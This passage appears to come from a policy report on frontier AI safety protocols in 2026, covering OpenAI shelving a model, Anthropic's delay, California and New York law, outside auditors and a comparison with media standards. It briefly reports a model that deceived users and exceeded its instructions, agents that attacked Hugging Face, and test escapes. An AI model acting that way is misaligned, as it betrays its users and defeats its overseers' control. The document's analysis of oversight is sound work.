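OpenAI also had other reasons to shelve the model. A system that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, particularly for businesses that give it access to their files. California's attorney general was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and another incident would have been very damaging. The White House accord on AI safety, which OpenAI signed, was a day away.

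The delay probably cost OpenAI less than it first appeared. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement. A harder test would be a company withholding its only competitive model for many months while rivals sold theirs.

### Anthropic's delay without a promise

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next frontier model. He could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic no longer had a rule requiring a delay. Since April, its policy had stated only that the company remained free to pause.

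The delay was not obviously expensive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs. The delay also applied to general release, which leaves open how much Anthropic would use the model itself. Some of the risks that protocols address, such as an escape from a test, arise before release.

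Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model. The 2026 cases suggest that willingness can matter even when the written requirement is vague or missing. But these cases came after the summer's escapes, when regulators, journalists and the companies' own staff were paying close attention, which could explain the restraint at least as well as the protocols do.

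If OpenAI still holds back models that fail its tests a year after the last public incident, the case that its protocol, rather than public attention, explains this restraint will be much stronger. That case would be weaker if a rival with no protocol showed the same restraint.

### Publishing a protocol becomes a legal duty

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and explain any material change. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code asks signatories for a comparable document. Companies that ignored their Seoul promise will have to comply with these laws if the laws cover them.

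Laws in California and Europe have led companies to write separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the laws' requirements, while its Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's legal framework is stricter than its voluntary one in some respects. The voluntary framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It includes large-scale attempts to manipulate people, which OpenAI had dropped from the voluntary framework in 2025, though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

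OpenAI also promises in the legal document not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. California could therefore penalise the company for breaking that promise. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state would have to show that OpenAI had ignored its own judgment. That would be difficult without access to internal records.

Separating the documents has drawbacks. SB 53 requires a protocol but not a promise to pause, so Anthropic was free to remove its own promise less than two months after the law took effect. Making promises enforceable may even lead companies to promise less, since anything in the legal document can become evidence against them. The separation does let them publish ambitious goals elsewhere without that fear. A minimum standard set by law would avoid the problem, but legislators would have to decide what level of safety is enough,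 which the companies have struggled to do.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 requires each of its six signatories to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not this accord.

OpenAI had already announced on 16 November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This arrangement goes well beyond an audit of a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

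Auditors would be most useful if they could check the judgments that protocols leave to companies. Before the summer, for example, an auditor with full access might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring the model that later attacked Hugging Face. The accord's deadline does not guarantee that kind of access.

Few organisations have the skills for this work. METR helped invent these protocols, compares them across companies, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and assesses OpenAI from the inside. Its experience makes it a good reviewer, but it would be better if the industry relied less heavily on one small group's judgment.

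### How protocols differ from media standards

Media standards seem a poor model for safety protocols, because anyone can test whether a platform labels an AI-generated video, while outsiders have a harder time checking whether a developer follows its safety protocol. Most of the differences between the two make protocols harder to enforce, but a few make them easier to adopt.

| Feature | Media standards | Safety protocols | Effect on adoption of protocols |
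|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Common and visible | Rare and often hidden | Hinders |
| Outside testing | Anyone can upload a file | Needs the developer's permission before release | Hinders |
| Cost of compliance | Engineering work and perhaps some engagement | Can mean delaying or giving up a release | Hinders |
| Number of companies | Thousands of toolmakers, platforms and publishers | A few leading developers | Mostly helps |
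| Dependence on others | A label needs several companies to cooperate | One company can do most of the work alone | Helps, except at the highest thresholds |

Rare failures matter because a good record then proves little. Indicator could estimate how often platforms labelled AI content by making 516 posts in three weeks. Now suppose that a careless developer has a serious failure in 2% of its releases and a careful one in 0.2%, and that each releases ten models a year. The chance that the careless developer gets through five years without a failure is

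0.98^50 ≈ 36%.

The careful developer has about a 90% chance of five clean years, only two and a half times the other company's chance, even though its failure rate is a tenth as high. Customers and regulators can't wait until the record shows which company to trust.

Outsiders therefore need to see near misses and internal test results, which developers control. A model's behaviour before release matters most here, but outsiders can't test it then without the developer's permission. In the Hugging Face case, the failure became public because the agents attacked another company. Good conduct can be hidden too. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and other developers may have dropped models without the public knowing.

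Holding back a model also costs far more than attaching metadata. A platform that labels an AI video still shows it, whereas a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. The loss is greatest when the models are close in quality, because customers can switch easily. This is one reason to expect developers to publish protocols more readily than they follow the protocols' most expensive parts.

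Having few developers helps adoption. A regulator or journalist can follow six companies much more closely than thousands of toolmakers, and the companies' leaders can meet in one room. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a protocol, researchers compare the versions within days. But having so few also makes each company's decision matter more. If one of the six abandons its protocol, the other five face a strong competitor with fewer constraints, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on a joint response.

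A developer can also implement most of a protocol by itself. OpenAI could monitor its own training runs without waiting for anyone, whereas C2PA credentials were of little use to viewers until platforms read them. Some safeguards also give developers a commercial reason to adopt them whatever their rivals do, since the security that keeps a dangerous model from thieves also protects a valuable product.

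That advantage disappears at the highest thresholds. Anthropic thinks that stopping the most capable state attackers would need government help, and that its strictest recommendations work only if other developers follow them too. If so, no company can deliver the most important parts of a protocol alone.
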